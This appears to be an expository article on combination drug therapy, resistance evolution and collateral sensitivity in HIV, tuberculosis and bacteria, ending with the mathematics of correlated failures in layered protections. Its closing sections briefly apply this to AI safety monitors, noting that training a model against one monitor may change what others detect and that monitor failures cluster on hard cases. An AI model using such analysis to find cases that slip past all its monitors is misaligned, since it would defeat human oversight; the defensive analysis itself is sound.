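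In a South African study of efavirenz, lamivudine and zidovudine, resistance appeared in a different but equally regular order. Of the 21 patients with resistance to one drug, 19 were resistant to efavirenz. All 20 patients with resistance to two drugs were resistant to efavirenz and lamivudine. Lamivudine, which usually failed first in the other combination, therefore usually failed second in this one.

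Feder and colleagues saw similar patterns in a database of virus sequences from 6,717 people on triple therapy. Lamivudine usually failed first in combinations with a protease inhibitor such as nelfinavir, but in combinations with a drug from the same class as efavirenz, that drug usually failed first. Differences in mutation rates could not explain this. Lamivudine resistance is also unlikely to have been common before treatment, because the main mutation behind it makes the virus much less fit without the drug.

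Differences in how long the drugs last or where they reach could explain the order. After a missed dose, nelfinavir and stavudine soon lose most of their effect, which may leave lamivudine working alone. Efavirenz lasts even longer than lamivudine, so it would be the one left alone in the other combination. Alternatively, the drugs may reach different parts of the body. Nelfinavir and stavudine penetrate the brain poorly, so virus there may be exposed to little except lamivudine.

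Feder and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients on lamivudine, stavudine and nelfinavir under each of these explanations. With missed doses, resistance appeared in the right order, but nearly all of it in the first year. Of the simulated patients who had no resistance by then, 95.3% kept the virus suppressed for the full ten years. But in a cohort of 2,692 real patients in British Columbia, resistance was still appearing more than five years into treatment. The simulation of uneven penetration produced resistance in later years, but only to lamivudine.

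In the trial, resistance developed over two years in 24% of the patients who took nelfinavir and 6% of those who took boosted lopinavir in its place. Lopinavir lasts longer in the body and penetrates the brain better, so lamivudine would less often be the only active drug. But boosted protease inhibitors may also be strong enough to hold back a virus that resists one of the other drugs, as Pennings suggested, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

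Some evidence also goes against the idea that long-lasting drugs fail because interrupting treatment leaves patients with only one drug. In a trial of planned interruptions, some patients stopped the long-lasting drug several days before the others, or switched to short-lived drugs before stopping. These patients had about as many resistance mutations as those who stopped everything at once, according to *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*. Pennings proposes that interruptions cause resistance mainly by letting the virus grow back, which takes about four weeks. The larger population contains more resistant mutants, and treatment selects them when it resumes.

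The evidence on tuberculosis is mixed too. Drugs differ in how well they penetrate damaged areas of the lung, and *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* reviews studies in which some areas effectively received a single drug. But when Dheda and colleagues examined patients whose treatment for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis had failed, they found that only a minority of areas had effectively received a single drug. Increased resistance was associated with low drug concentrations, including in areas where several drugs were present.

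### Tolerance gives resistance time to arise

A tolerant bacterium takes longer than usual to die when exposed to an antibiotic. It is not resistant, because the usual concentration of the drug still stops it from growing. It often survives by staying dormant, since many antibiotics kill only bacteria that are growing. Dormancy can protect against drugs with unrelated targets, as an efflux pump can.

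In *Evolution of Antibiotic Tolerance Shapes Resistance Development in Chronic Pseudomonas aeruginosa Infections*, researchers repeatedly exposed *P. aeruginosa* to tobramycin and ciprofloxacin together, at the doses used in patients. After seven to nine rounds, the share of bacteria that survived had risen 10,000- to 100,000-fold. Every population had become highly tolerant to both drugs without becoming much more resistant to either. On average, the bacteria now took three hours to start growing, the same length of time as each exposure.

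Tolerance also helps resistance evolve. Suppose an infection contains ten bacteria that resist rifampicin, and a second drug kills 99.9% of bacteria between doses. On average, 0.01 of the ten will survive, so they will probably all die. If the bacteria also tolerate the second drug, and it kills only 90% of them, one will survive on average. That survivor can multiply when the second drug's concentration falls before the next dose, and rifampicin will not stop it.

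A team that included the biophysicist Nathalie Balaban found evidence of this in two hospital patients in Jerusalem with bloodstream infections of MRSA, a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. In one case, described in CIDRAP's *Antibiotic tolerance can affect combo treatments, study finds* (2020), the patient first took vancomycin, and tolerant bacteria appeared within four days. Doctors then added rifampicin, and on day 8 they replaced vancomycin with daptomycin. Earlier studies had found that rifampicin and daptomycin worked well together against difficult MRSA infections.

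This time the combination did not work. The bacteria that had become tolerant to vancomycin were also tolerant to daptomycin, and in the laboratory they quickly became resistant to rifampicin. Bacteria from the patient's first day of treatment, before tolerance appeared, did not. The researchers also found that tolerance to ampicillin or norfloxacin promoted resistance in *E. coli* under some drug combinations.

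Two patients are too few to show how often this happens. Hospital laboratories have no routine test for tolerance, so doctors usually do not know whether they are treating tolerant bacteria. Andrew Berti and Elizabeth Hirsch, pharmacy researchers who wrote a commentary on the study, told Scientific American (*Bacteria "Tolerant" of One Antibiotic Are More Likely to Develop Resistance*) that they still see a clear role for combinations in documented staphylococcal infections. They said these combinations still suppress resistance in bacteria that are not tolerant.

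### Why synergy can speed up resistance

Two drugs are synergistic if together they inhibit a microbe more than their separate effects would predict, and antagonistic if they inhibit it less. Researchers often predict the combined effect by multiplying the separate effects. If each drug alone reduces growth to 80% of normal, the two together should reduce it to 64%, so a pair that reduces it to 40% is synergistic.

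Doctors often prefer synergistic drug pairs because they achieve more with the same amount of drug. *Accelerated evolution of resistance in multidrug environments* (Hegreness, Shoresh and colleagues, 2008) argues that these pairs also give resistant mutants a larger advantage. A mutant that resists one drug escapes both that drug's direct effect and its strengthening effect on the other drug.

The invented figures below compare two drug pairs that suppress susceptible bacteria equally well. For simplicity, the mutation gives complete resistance to one drug.

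| Pair | Growth with either drug alone | Growth with both drugs | Growth of a mutant that resists one drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Antagonistic | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The mutation doubles the growth rate under the synergistic pair but raises it by only a quarter under the antagonistic one. In extreme cases of antagonism, the first drug weakens the second so much that bacteria grow faster with both drugs than with the second alone. A mutation that gives a bacterium resistance to the first drug then harms it by exposing it to the full effect of the second.

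Hegreness and colleagues grew hundreds of *E. coli* populations in different concentrations of four drug pairs, moving a small sample of each to fresh medium every day for about 15 days. They measured how quickly each population's growth rate recovered. Doxycycline and erythromycin are strongly synergistic, and bacteria adapted faster to some mixtures of the two than to either drug alone. Bacteria never adapted faster to mixtures of doxycycline and ciprofloxacin, an antagonistic pair, than to the single drugs, and sometimes adapted more slowly.

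Across 116 combinations of drugs and doses, the correlation between synergy and the rate of adaptation was 0.68. It was still 0.53 after controlling for drug pair, so differences between the four pairs do not fully explain the result. But other causes may have contributed. For example, doxycycline and erythromycin both block protein production, so a single mutation may have helped the bacteria against both.

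Jahn and colleagues found no such relationship in their larger set of drug pairs. The median resistance score was 0.28 for synergistic pairs and 0.29 for antagonistic ones, and the correlation between synergy and resistance was close to zero. But Hegreness and colleagues kept the doses constant and measured how fast growth recovered, while Jahn and colleagues raised the doses and measured how resistant the bacteria were at the end. Synergy may speed up early adaptation without affecting how resistant the bacteria eventually become.

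Neither experiment measured how quickly the drugs would clear an infection in a patient. *Optimal Drug Synergy in Antimicrobial Treatments* points out that antagonistic pairs kill susceptible bacteria more slowly, which leaves more time for resistance to emerge. Hegreness and colleagues accept that synergistic pairs may be better when doctors can use doses high enough to kill resistant mutants too. They think antagonistic pairs are most likely to help when concentrations stay close to the MIC.

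### One antibiotic or two in ordinary infections

For most bacterial infections, trials have not found the large benefit that combinations bring in HIV and tuberculosis. In a 2014 Cochrane review, Paul and colleagues pooled 69 trials with 7,863 participants, most of whom had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The trials compared a beta-lactam antibiotic alone with a beta-lactam plus an aminoglycoside, another class of antibiotic. Adding the aminoglycoside did not reduce deaths, and it caused more kidney damage.

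Some trials also recorded whether resistance emerged. Bliziotis and colleagues pooled eight of these in 2005 and found no significant difference in resistance between patients given one drug and those given two. Resistance was uncommon enough that the analysis could have missed a modest benefit from the second drug.

Results for *Staphylococcus aureus* are similar, even though combinations clearly affect it in the laboratory. *Combination therapy delays antimicrobial resistance after adaptive laboratory evolution of Staphylococcus aureus* reports that adding rifampicin to other antibiotics generally delayed resistance to them but did not prevent it. In the ARREST trial, Thwaites and colleagues (2018) added either rifampicin or a placebo to standard antibiotics for 758 adults with *S. aureus* in their blood. Within 12 weeks, treatment had failed, the infection had returned or the patient had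 died in 17% of the rifampicin group and 18% of the placebo group.

The CAMERA2 trial (Tong and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adding a beta-lactam to vancomycin or daptomycin improved outcomes in 352 adults with MRSA bloodstream infections. Bacteria remained in the blood on day 5 in 11% of patients on the combination and 20% of those on standard treatment. But the combination did not significantly reduce a combined measure of death, persistent infection, relapse and treatment failure. The trial was stopped early because 23% of patients on the combination developed kidney injury, compared with 6% on standard treatment. *Growth Arrest of Staphylococcus aureus Induces Daptomycin Tolerance via Cell Wall Remodelling* describes similar results from clinical studies of daptomycin, in which adding a second drug seemed to help clear the bacteria but did more harm to the kidneys, with little evidence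 that more patients survived.

The difference probably arises because resistance that develops during treatment causes relatively few of the failures in ordinary infections. Treatment often lasts only days or weeks, and the immune system helps clear the remaining bacteria. Many patients recover on one effective antibiotic before resistance can develop, so a second drug prevents little resistance but adds its own side effects. Tuberculosis treatment lasts for months and HIV treatment for life, and in both diseases resistance was a main reason that single drugs failed.

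A second antibiotic can still help when doctors must start treatment before they know which bacterium is responsible. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues note that two drugs are then more likely than one to include a drug that works. This benefit can exist even if no resistance evolves during treatment.

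## Collateral sensitivity: resistance to one drug, weakness to another

Collateral sensitivity occurs when resistance to one drug increases susceptibility to another, the opposite of cross-resistance. Shapiro (2019), in *mSphere of Influence*, credits Szybalski and Bryson with first describing it, from experiments in 1952 with *E. coli* and fifteen antibiotics.

Researchers usually measure the change in sensitivity by dividing the second drug's MIC for the resistant strain by its MIC for the strain's ancestor. A ratio above 1 means cross-resistance, and a ratio below 1 means collateral sensitivity. If 8 milligrams per litre of the second drug stops the ancestor and 2 milligrams per litre stops the resistant strain, the ratio is 1/4, and the resistant strain is four times as sensitive. Roemhild and Andersson (2021) report in *Mechanisms and therapeutic potential of collateral sensitivity to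 antibiotics* that the change is usually less than fivefold, though some changes are much larger.

Collateral sensitivity must also come from a genetic change, which distinguishes it from synergy. A strain that grows poorly even without drugs can look sensitive to every drug, so a careful test compares its growth with and without the second drug.

### How a weaker membrane potential disables the pumps

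The first mechanism researchers worked out involves aminoglycosides, the class of antibiotics that includes streptomycin and gentamicin. A bacterium pumps protons out of the cell, which maintains a difference in charge and acidity across its inner membrane. This difference, called the proton-motive force, supplies energy for moving other substances across the membrane.

Aminoglycosides need the proton-motive force to enter the cell. A mutation that weakens this force, for example in the potassium transporter gene *trkH*, makes the bacterium resistant by keeping some of the drug out. But the main pump that *E. coli* uses to expel antibiotics, AcrAB-TolC, runs on the same force. When the force is weaker, the pump expels less, so other drugs build up inside the cell. Roemhild and Andersson report that the minimum inhibitory concentrations of several other classes, including beta-lactams and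 tetracyclines, are generally two to four times lower in these mutants. The weaker pump does little to reduce aminoglycoside resistance, because AcrAB-TolC does not protect against aminoglycosides.

In *Bacterial evolution of antibiotic hypersensitivity* (2013), Lázár, Singh and colleagues sequenced 14 aminoglycoside-resistant clones and found that every one had a mutation likely to affect the membrane potential. Putting a single *trkH* mutation into ordinary *E. coli* weakened the membrane potential, gave mild resistance to aminoglycosides and increased sensitivity to other classes of antibiotic.

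They also gave some bacteria extra copies of the pump's genes. In ordinary bacteria, the extra pumps gave significant resistance to four antibiotics. In mutants with a weaker membrane potential, they gave much less, as expected if the pumps were short of energy. The same pump can therefore cause cross-resistance when a *marR* mutation increases the number of pumps, or collateral sensitivity when a *trkH* mutation reduces their power.

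### How a *lon* mutation exposes *E. coli* to nitrofurantoin

Mutations in the gene *lon* make *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic tigecycline but more than 16 times as sensitive to nitrofurantoin. The gene codes for an enzyme, Lon, that breaks down other proteins. Roemhild, Linkevicius and Andersson (2020), in *Molecular mechanisms of collateral sensitivity to the antibiotic nitrofurantoin*, traced the extra sensitivity to several causes that act together.

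Nitrofurantoin is inactive until bacterial enzymes convert it into a form that damages DNA. The *lon* mutant makes more of one of these enzymes, so it activates more of the drug. The damage triggers the SOS response, in which the cell repairs its DNA and makes a protein, SulA, that stops it from dividing. Normally, Lon breaks down SulA, and the cell starts dividing again soon after the repair. In the mutant, SulA accumulates and the cell remains unable to divide.

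The researchers tested this explanation by changing another gene, *lexA*, so that DNA damage could no longer trigger the SOS response. With this change, the *lon* mutants recovered about two-thirds of their lost tolerance of nitrofurantoin. The remaining third must have other causes, such as the extra activation of the drug.

Collateral sensitivity can also arise within a single protein. Many resistant bacteria carry the gene for CTX-M-15, an enzyme that destroys beta-lactam antibiotics. Roemhild and Andersson describe a mutation in this gene that raises the MIC of one beta-lactam, mecillinam, 50-fold and lowers the MIC of another, cefotaxime, 20-fold, probably because the changes that help the enzyme bind mecillinam make it worse at binding cefotaxime.

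### Mapping each drug against all the others

To find these effects systematically, researchers grow separate populations of bacteria with each drug until they adapt, then test every population against every other drug. They record the results in a matrix, with a row for each drug the bacteria adapted to and a column for each drug tested. Each entry shows how adapting to one drug changed sensitivity to another, and 24 drugs give 552 entries. A similar matrix could show how training a model against one monitor changes what other monitors detect.

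Lázár and colleagues grew ten populations of *E. coli* with each of 24 antibiotics for about 140 generations, at a dose that initially halved growth. For 12 of the drugs, they also started 96 populations per drug on rising doses. After 240 to 384 generations, many of the survivors had MICs 20 to 328 times as high as at the start. The researchers then compared the adapted populations' growth with that of ten control populations never exposed to an antibiotic. They counted a change in sensitivity only if growth differed by at least 10% and a general growth defect did not explain the difference.

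At least 35% of the drug pairs showed collateral sensitivity in at least one direction, usually with MICs 2 to 10 times lower. Of these interactions, 44% involved aminoglycosides. The effect never appeared between drugs that target the same part of the cell's machinery. The maps from the constant-dose and rising-dose experiments agreed on 85% of interactions.

*Use of collateral sensitivity networks to design drug cycling protocols* (Imamovic and Sommer, 2013) mapped how resistance to each of 23 antibiotics changed the sensitivity of *E. coli* to the others. It identified hundreds of sets of drugs that doctors might use in turn. In the laboratory, alternating gentamicin (an aminoglycoside) with cefuroxime (a beta-lactam) selected against resistance to either drug.

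### Two drugs that close each other's escape routes

Collateral sensitivity is reciprocal if resistance to drug A increases sensitivity to drug B and resistance to B increases sensitivity to A. It is one-way if only one of these is true.

In this invented example, mutation *a* makes a bacterium four times as resistant to drug A and four times as sensitive to drug B. Mutation *b* does the reverse. The ancestor has an MIC of 1 for each drug, and the two mutations' effects multiply.

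| Strain | MIC of A | MIC of B | Grows with A at 2? | Grows with B at 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Mutation *a* | 4 | 1/4 | Yes | No |
| Mutation *b* | 1/4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Both mutations | 1 | 1 | No | No |

Suppose a doctor starts with drug A at a concentration of 2. The ancestor stops growing, and bacteria with mutation *a* take over. The doctor then switches to drug B at the same concentration. These bacteria need an MIC for B above 2 to grow, but theirs is 1/4. Even if they acquire mutation *b*, their MIC for B rises only to 1, and they lose their resistance to A.

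If the doctor gives both drugs at once at a concentration of 2, none of the four strains can grow. An ordinary pair of drugs would also stop any mutant that resisted only one of them, so collateral sensitivity adds nothing at these doses. Collateral sensitivity helps when the concentration of B falls, perhaps because the patient misses a dose. At a concentration of 0.5, drug B would no longer stop an ordinary mutant that resists A, but it would still stop one with mutation *a*. If B is absent, collateral sensitivity gives no protection.

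One-way sensitivity can be enough if the doctor uses the drugs in the right order. Suppose mutation *b* no longer increases sensitivity to A. Starting with A and switching to B still works, because bacteria with mutation *a* cannot become resistant enough to B. Starting with B and switching to A can fail, because bacteria with mutation *b* need only acquire mutation *a* to resist A, although they then lose their resistance to B.

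More detailed simulations in *Design principles of collateral sensitivity-based dosing strategies* (Aulin, Liakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) led to similar conclusions. Giving both drugs together or switching between them every day could suppress resistance. When the drugs alternated, their order mattered greatly. The sensitivity did not have to be reciprocal, which widens the choice of drugs because one-way sensitivity is common.

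The example also depends on each mutation raising resistance to one drug by the same factor as it lowers resistance to the other. If each mutation made bacteria 16 times as resistant to one drug but only four times as sensitive to the other, a strain with both mutations would have an MIC of 4 for each drug and could resist both. Baym, Stone and Kishony (2016), in *Multidrug evolutionary strategies to reverse antibiotic resistance*, warn that bacteria could build up resistance to both drugs this way, even if each individual mutation brings collateral sensitivity. Such an imbalance may be common. The 20- to 328-fold gains in resistance in Lázár and colleagues' rising-dose experiment are much larger than the usual 2- to 10-fold losses, although the gains often came from several mutations.

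Alternating drugs has slowed the evolution of resistance in bacteria. Kim, Lieberman and Kishony (2014), in *Alternating antibiotic treatments constrain evolutionary paths to multidrug resistance*, found that bacteria exposed to alternating drugs acquired mutations in different genes than bacteria exposed to a single drug. The average cross-resistance of mutants with one resistance mutation helped predict whether alternation would slow evolution. Collateral sensitivity may not explain all of the benefit, since *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity* attributes some effects of switching drugs to other causes.

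### Making resistance a disadvantage

With drug B at a concentration of 0.5, the ancestor in the example can grow but bacteria with mutation *a* cannot. Resistance to A is now a disadvantage, so any remaining susceptible bacteria will replace the resistant ones. Baym and colleagues call this reversal selection inversion. They suggest first using it to remove the resistant bacteria, then treating the infection with the original antibiotic.

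Withdrawing an antibiotic rarely achieves this. Baym and colleagues explain that resistance often burdens bacteria too little for susceptible strains to replace resistant ones quickly, and further mutations can reduce the burden. Drugs that block a resistance mechanism do not achieve it either. Clavulanic acid, for example, blocks some of the enzymes that destroy beta-lactams. It removes the advantage of having those enzymes but does not necessarily make them a disadvantage.

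Baym and colleagues describe three routes to selection inversion. One is collateral sensitivity, the only route that works without both drugs present at the same time. Another relies on the extreme antagonism found in some drug pairs. The third uses a resistance mutation that makes two drugs more synergistic. In 2016 they knew of no pair of antibiotics for which resistance consistently increased synergy, though gefitinib and a second drug do become synergistic in lung cancer cells that resist gefitinib.

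Selection inversion could also work against resistance genes that bacteria pass to one another. Many bacteria acquire *tet* genes, which code for pumps that expel tetracycline. These pumps also make the bacteria more sensitive to aminoglycosides, salt and fusaric acid. Baym and colleagues describe a search among soil microbes that found more compounds selecting against one of these genes, *tetA*.

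Doctors would need to identify the resistance mechanism before choosing such a treatment. They often have to prescribe within minutes, but isolating and analysing the bacteria takes hours or days.

### Using viruses to select against drug pumps

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It attaches to a particular structure on the cell's surface, and bacteria often become resistant by losing or changing that structure. If the structure is part of a drug pump, losing it protects the bacteria from the phage but makes them more vulnerable to antibiotics. Choosing a phage to create this tradeoff is called phage steering.

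In 2016, Chan and colleagues described a phage, OMKO1, that infects *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* by attaching to OprM, the outer part of two of the bacterium's drug pumps. Bacteria that evolved resistance to the phage became more sensitive to several antibiotics. The pumps help the bacteria survive antibiotics but also let the phage infect them. In 2018, the group reported using the phage with the antibiotic ceftazidime to treat one patient's infected aortic graft. The infection appeared to resolve, but a single case cannot show whether the loss of pumps was responsible.

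Bacteria can escape a phage and still keep the pump. Burmeister and colleagues (2020) studied an *E. coli* phage that needs both TolC, the outer part of the AcrAB-TolC pump, and lipopolysaccharide, a molecule that covers the cell's surface. Some phage-resistant mutants had lost TolC and were more sensitive to tetracycline. Others had changed their lipopolysaccharide instead, which affected their sensitivity to antibiotics differently. Phage steering is therefore most reliable when bacteria can escape only by changing the pump.

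### Bacteria can reach resistance by different routes

A matrix gives a useful prediction only if bacteria that adapt to the same drug usually change in the same way. Lázár and colleagues found very similar patterns of sensitivity across their parallel populations. But they judged each drug pair by the average of ten populations, which can hide exceptions, and a patient's infection might be one of them.

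Nichol, Rutter and colleagues (2019), in *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution*, showed that when *E. coli* populations are exposed to the same antibiotic, some can become more sensitive to a second drug while others become more resistant to it. Roemhild and Andersson attribute such differences to chance in which mutations arise first, since several mutations can give resistance to the same drug but have different side effects. Barbosa, Römhild and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary stability of collateral sensitivity to antibiotics in the model pathogen*, report that researchers have seen the same variation in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, *Enterococcus faecalis* and a leukaemia cell line.

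Population size can also change the result. Barbosa and colleagues cite an experiment in which a pair of antibiotics consistently produced collateral sensitivity in *Staphylococcus aureus* populations of about a million, but complete cross-resistance in populations of about a billion. This is probably because the larger populations contained rare mutations that protected against both drugs. If such a mutation occurred once in 100 million cells, a population of a million would contain 0.01 mutants on average, and a population of a billion would contain 10. Small laboratory cultures may therefore make collateral sensitivity look more dependable than it would be in a large infection.

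Knowing the mutation can improve the prediction. Shapiro cites work showing that, in *E. coli* from patients, the patterns were similar across strains and generally predictable from the mechanism of resistance. A doctor who could identify that mechanism would not have to rely on the average for the drug.

### What happens after the switch to the second drug

Collateral sensitivity might also disappear as the bacteria keep evolving. Barbosa and colleagues tested this in *P. aeruginosa* with two pairs of antibiotics that showed reciprocal sensitivity. They took bacteria resistant to one drug and exposed them to gradually rising doses of the other. In some treatments they also kept the first drug present.

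About half of the populations died out with streptomycin and piperacillin, compared with only about 10% with carbenicillin and gentamicin. All of the extinctions with the second pair followed a switch from gentamicin to carbenicillin. Gradual dose increases give bacteria more chance to adapt than a sudden full dose, so this was a demanding test of the trade-off.

The order of carbenicillin and gentamicin also determined the survivors' resistance. Every population that switched from carbenicillin to gentamicin became resistant to gentamicin and stayed resistant to carbenicillin. After the opposite switch, the survivors became resistant to carbenicillin, and some became sensitive to gentamicin again. A doctor would need that renewed sensitivity to keep alternating the drugs.

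One possible reason is that the gentamicin-resistant bacteria grew much more slowly than their ancestor. Losing that resistance may have let them grow faster as well as tolerate carbenicillin better. Continuing gentamicin made extinction more likely overall, but the populations that survived were resistant to both drugs.

The effect can also fade without antibiotics. *Evolutionary Instability of Collateral Susceptibility Networks in Ciprofloxacin-Resistant Clinical Escherichia coli Strains* describes an experiment with five strains from urinary infections that researchers had made resistant to ciprofloxacin in the laboratory. Four of the five initially had the same pattern of sensitivity to gentamicin and fosfomycin. After 300 generations without antibiotics, most of the collateral effects had disappeared, and some populations had become less resistant to ciprofloxacin. A doctor who relied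 on a patient's old resistance record could therefore choose the wrong second drug.

### Hospital bacteria mostly resist several drugs together

If reciprocal collateral sensitivity were common in patients, bacteria that resist one drug should often be susceptible to another. Fewer bacteria would then resist both drugs than if the two resistances were independent. Beckley and Wright (2021), in *Identification of antibiotic pairs that evade concurrent resistance*, looked for this pattern in 448,563 test results from 23 hospitals in the Pittsburgh area between 2015 and 2018.

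Only 6 of 875 comparisons (0.7%) between two drugs in one species showed the pattern expected from reciprocal collateral sensitivity. In 465 comparisons (53%), resistance to one drug was associated with resistance to the other. Resistance to three drugs was also more common than expected from the rates of resistance to pairs of drugs.

Beckley and Wright then looked within groups of bacteria already resistant to a particular drug. They found 69 pairs with the favourable pattern and 1,961 with the unfavourable one. Of the 12 strongest favourable cases, 8 involved an aminoglycoside, which is consistent with the laboratory work.

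These data do not rule out collateral sensitivity in patients. A fivefold fall in MIC does not appear in them if the bacteria stay in the same clinical category, such as susceptible. The analysis also tested for reciprocal effects, so it could miss one-way ones. Bacteria can also resist several drugs because they have acquired several resistance genes, often on the same piece of transferable DNA, and this could hide collateral sensitivity caused by any one of them. The hospital records show that a doctor cannot count on resistance to one drug bringing sensitivity to another, but they cannot isolate the effect of a single mutation.

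*Evolutionary trajectories determine feasibility of collateral sensitivity-based antibiotic treatment strategies*, a more recent study, tested individual mutations. The researchers built 13 strains of *E. coli* with resistance mutations, most common in bacteria from patients, and tested them against 23 antibiotics. They found 38 cases of reduced susceptibility and only two of collateral sensitivity, both weak. Bacteria in evolution experiments often acquire several mutations, and these may not be the ones that matter in patients, which could explain why collateral sensitivity is much more common in the laboratory than in hospital records.

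Some evidence suggests that laboratory results can carry over to patients. Roemhild and Andersson describe one patient with a *P. aeruginosa* infection that contained several resistant groups of bacteria. During treatment, their proportions changed as predicted from laboratory tests of collateral sensitivity. However, a study of *P. aeruginosa* from the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis found no consistent sensitivities in resistant bacteria.

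### No clinical trial has yet shown a benefit

Roemhild and Andersson wrote in 2021 that they knew of no clinical study designed to test whether collateral sensitivity affects the evolution of resistance. The success of combination therapy for HIV and tuberculosis is not evidence that it does, because that success does not depend on collateral sensitivity.

Hospitals have tried rotating antibiotics, but Baym and colleagues report that strict rotation across whole hospitals did not improve patients' outcomes. Changing drugs according to an individual patient's condition looked more promising. The hospital trials were a poor test of collateral sensitivity. Beckley and Wright point out that the drugs often changed more slowly than patients came and went, so a single bacterial population might never be exposed to both drugs. The trials may also have used drug pairs with too little collateral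 sensitivity.

The laboratory study *Mutational basis of ceftazidime-borrelidin A collateral sensitivity in Escherichia coli* reports that combining ceftazidime with borrelidin A, a natural antimicrobial compound, greatly reduced the evolution of ceftazidime resistance. The bacteria also had less cross-resistance to other antibiotics and fewer of the small mutations usually found in resistance genes. Another laboratory study, *Impaired Membrane Energetics Underlies Collateral Sensitivity to Amphenicols During Meropenem Resistance Evolution*, links resistance to meropenem, a beta-lactam often reserved for serious infections, with sensitivity to amphenicols, the class that includes chloramphenicol.

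Both are experiments on *E. coli*, not trials in patients. *Dynamic collateral sensitivity profiles highlight opportunities and challenges for optimizing antibiotic treatments* lists variation between populations and poor repeatability among the obstacles to clinical use. The approach is probably most promising for long infections with a single strain, where doctors have time to identify the resistance mechanism and check that the expected sensitivity is still there before each change of drug.

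## How much stacked protections gain when their failures are correlated

Beckley and Wright's comparison with independence applies to any set of protections, not just drugs. If *n* protections each fail on a fraction *p* of cases, and their failures are independent, they all fail on a fraction *p*ⁿ of cases. Three protections that each fail on 10% of cases would all fail on 0.1% of cases.

Much of the appeal of defence in depth comes from this multiplication. The term originally described an army preparing several defensive lines, so that an attacker who broke through one still faced the next. In the 1950s and 1960s, American nuclear engineers adopted it for the successive barriers around a reactor's fuel, such as the metal cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment building. The psychologist James Reason later compared protections to slices of Swiss cheese, an image he popularised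 in a 2000 article on medical errors. Each slice has holes where the protection fails, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

Dung and Mai show how much the benefit of stacking protections depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in 10 if they were perfectly correlated. Most real protections fall between these extremes. Software engineers worked out much of the relevant mathematics in the 1980s, when they wanted to know whether several versions of a program would be safer than one.

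### Some cases are hard for every protection

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority's answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that these programs would usually fail together more often than if their failures were independent, even if the teams didn't influence one another. This is because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

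The model gives each input *x* a difficulty, θ(*x*), which is the share of programs that would fail on it if a great many programmers each wrote one. On any particular input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives the joint failure rate:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

Here *p* is the average difficulty, which is also the failure rate of a typical program, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so the joint failure rate is never below *p*². It equals *p*² only if every input is equally hard. The rate at which *n* programs all fail together is E[θⁿ].

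Suppose three protections each fail on 10% of cases, but 5% of cases are hard. Each protection fails with probability 0.8 on the hard cases and 0.063 on the other 95%, which keeps the average at 10%. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³, or about 2.6%. This is 26 times the 0.1% it would be if the failures were independent, and 99% of the joint failures are on hard cases.

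The first protection fails 10% of the time. Once it has failed, the case is probably harder than average, so the second fails 36% of the time. If both have failed, the case is very likely hard, so the third fails 72% of the time.

| Number of protections | Joint failure rate if independent | With 5% hard cases | If perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 10% |
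| 3 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.54% | 10% |

Improving the protections on the hard cases would also reduce joint failures far more than improving them on the easy cases, but a developer who judged each protection by its own average would choose the easy cases. Halving each protection's failure rate on the easy cases would lower its overall failure rate from 10% to 7%, but would barely change the rate at which all three fail together. Halving the failure rate on the hard cases would lower each protection's overall rate only to 8%, yet the joint rate would fall from 2.6% to 0.34%.

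A low failure rate does not make failures independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a typical program fails on only 0.58% of inputs, but nearly all of those failures fall on two rare inputs that most programs get wrong. Two programs fail together on 0.37% of inputs, whereas the figure would be 0.0034% if their failures were independent.

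Eckhardt and Lee's systems vote, so they fail whenever most of their programs fail. In one of their examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. A system of five programs fails about a hundred times less often than a single program. If failures were independent, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the 5 needed if failures were independent.

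Majority voting can increase errors on inputs that more than half of the programs get wrong, because each extra voter makes a wrong majority more likely. With the three protections above, at least two fail on 90% of hard cases, while a single one fails on 80%. A developer who blocked an answer only when most monitors flagged it would therefore do worse on these cases than with one monitor. Blocking an answer whenever any monitor flags it avoids this problem but causes more false alarms.

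### Protections that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same kind of development process, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If teams use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulties, and the joint failure rate becomes:

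P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

For example, suppose half the cases are long documents and half are short ones. Protection A fails on 18% of the long documents and 2% of the short ones, while protection B fails on 2% of the long ones and 18% of the short ones. Each fails on 10% of cases overall. On either kind of document, both fail with probability 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Two protections like A would fail together on 1.64% of cases.

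Negative covariance is the statistical counterpart of collateral sensitivity, because B is especially likely to catch the cases that get past A. But covariance describes a fixed set of cases, while collateral sensitivity arises when a pathogen changes in response to a drug.

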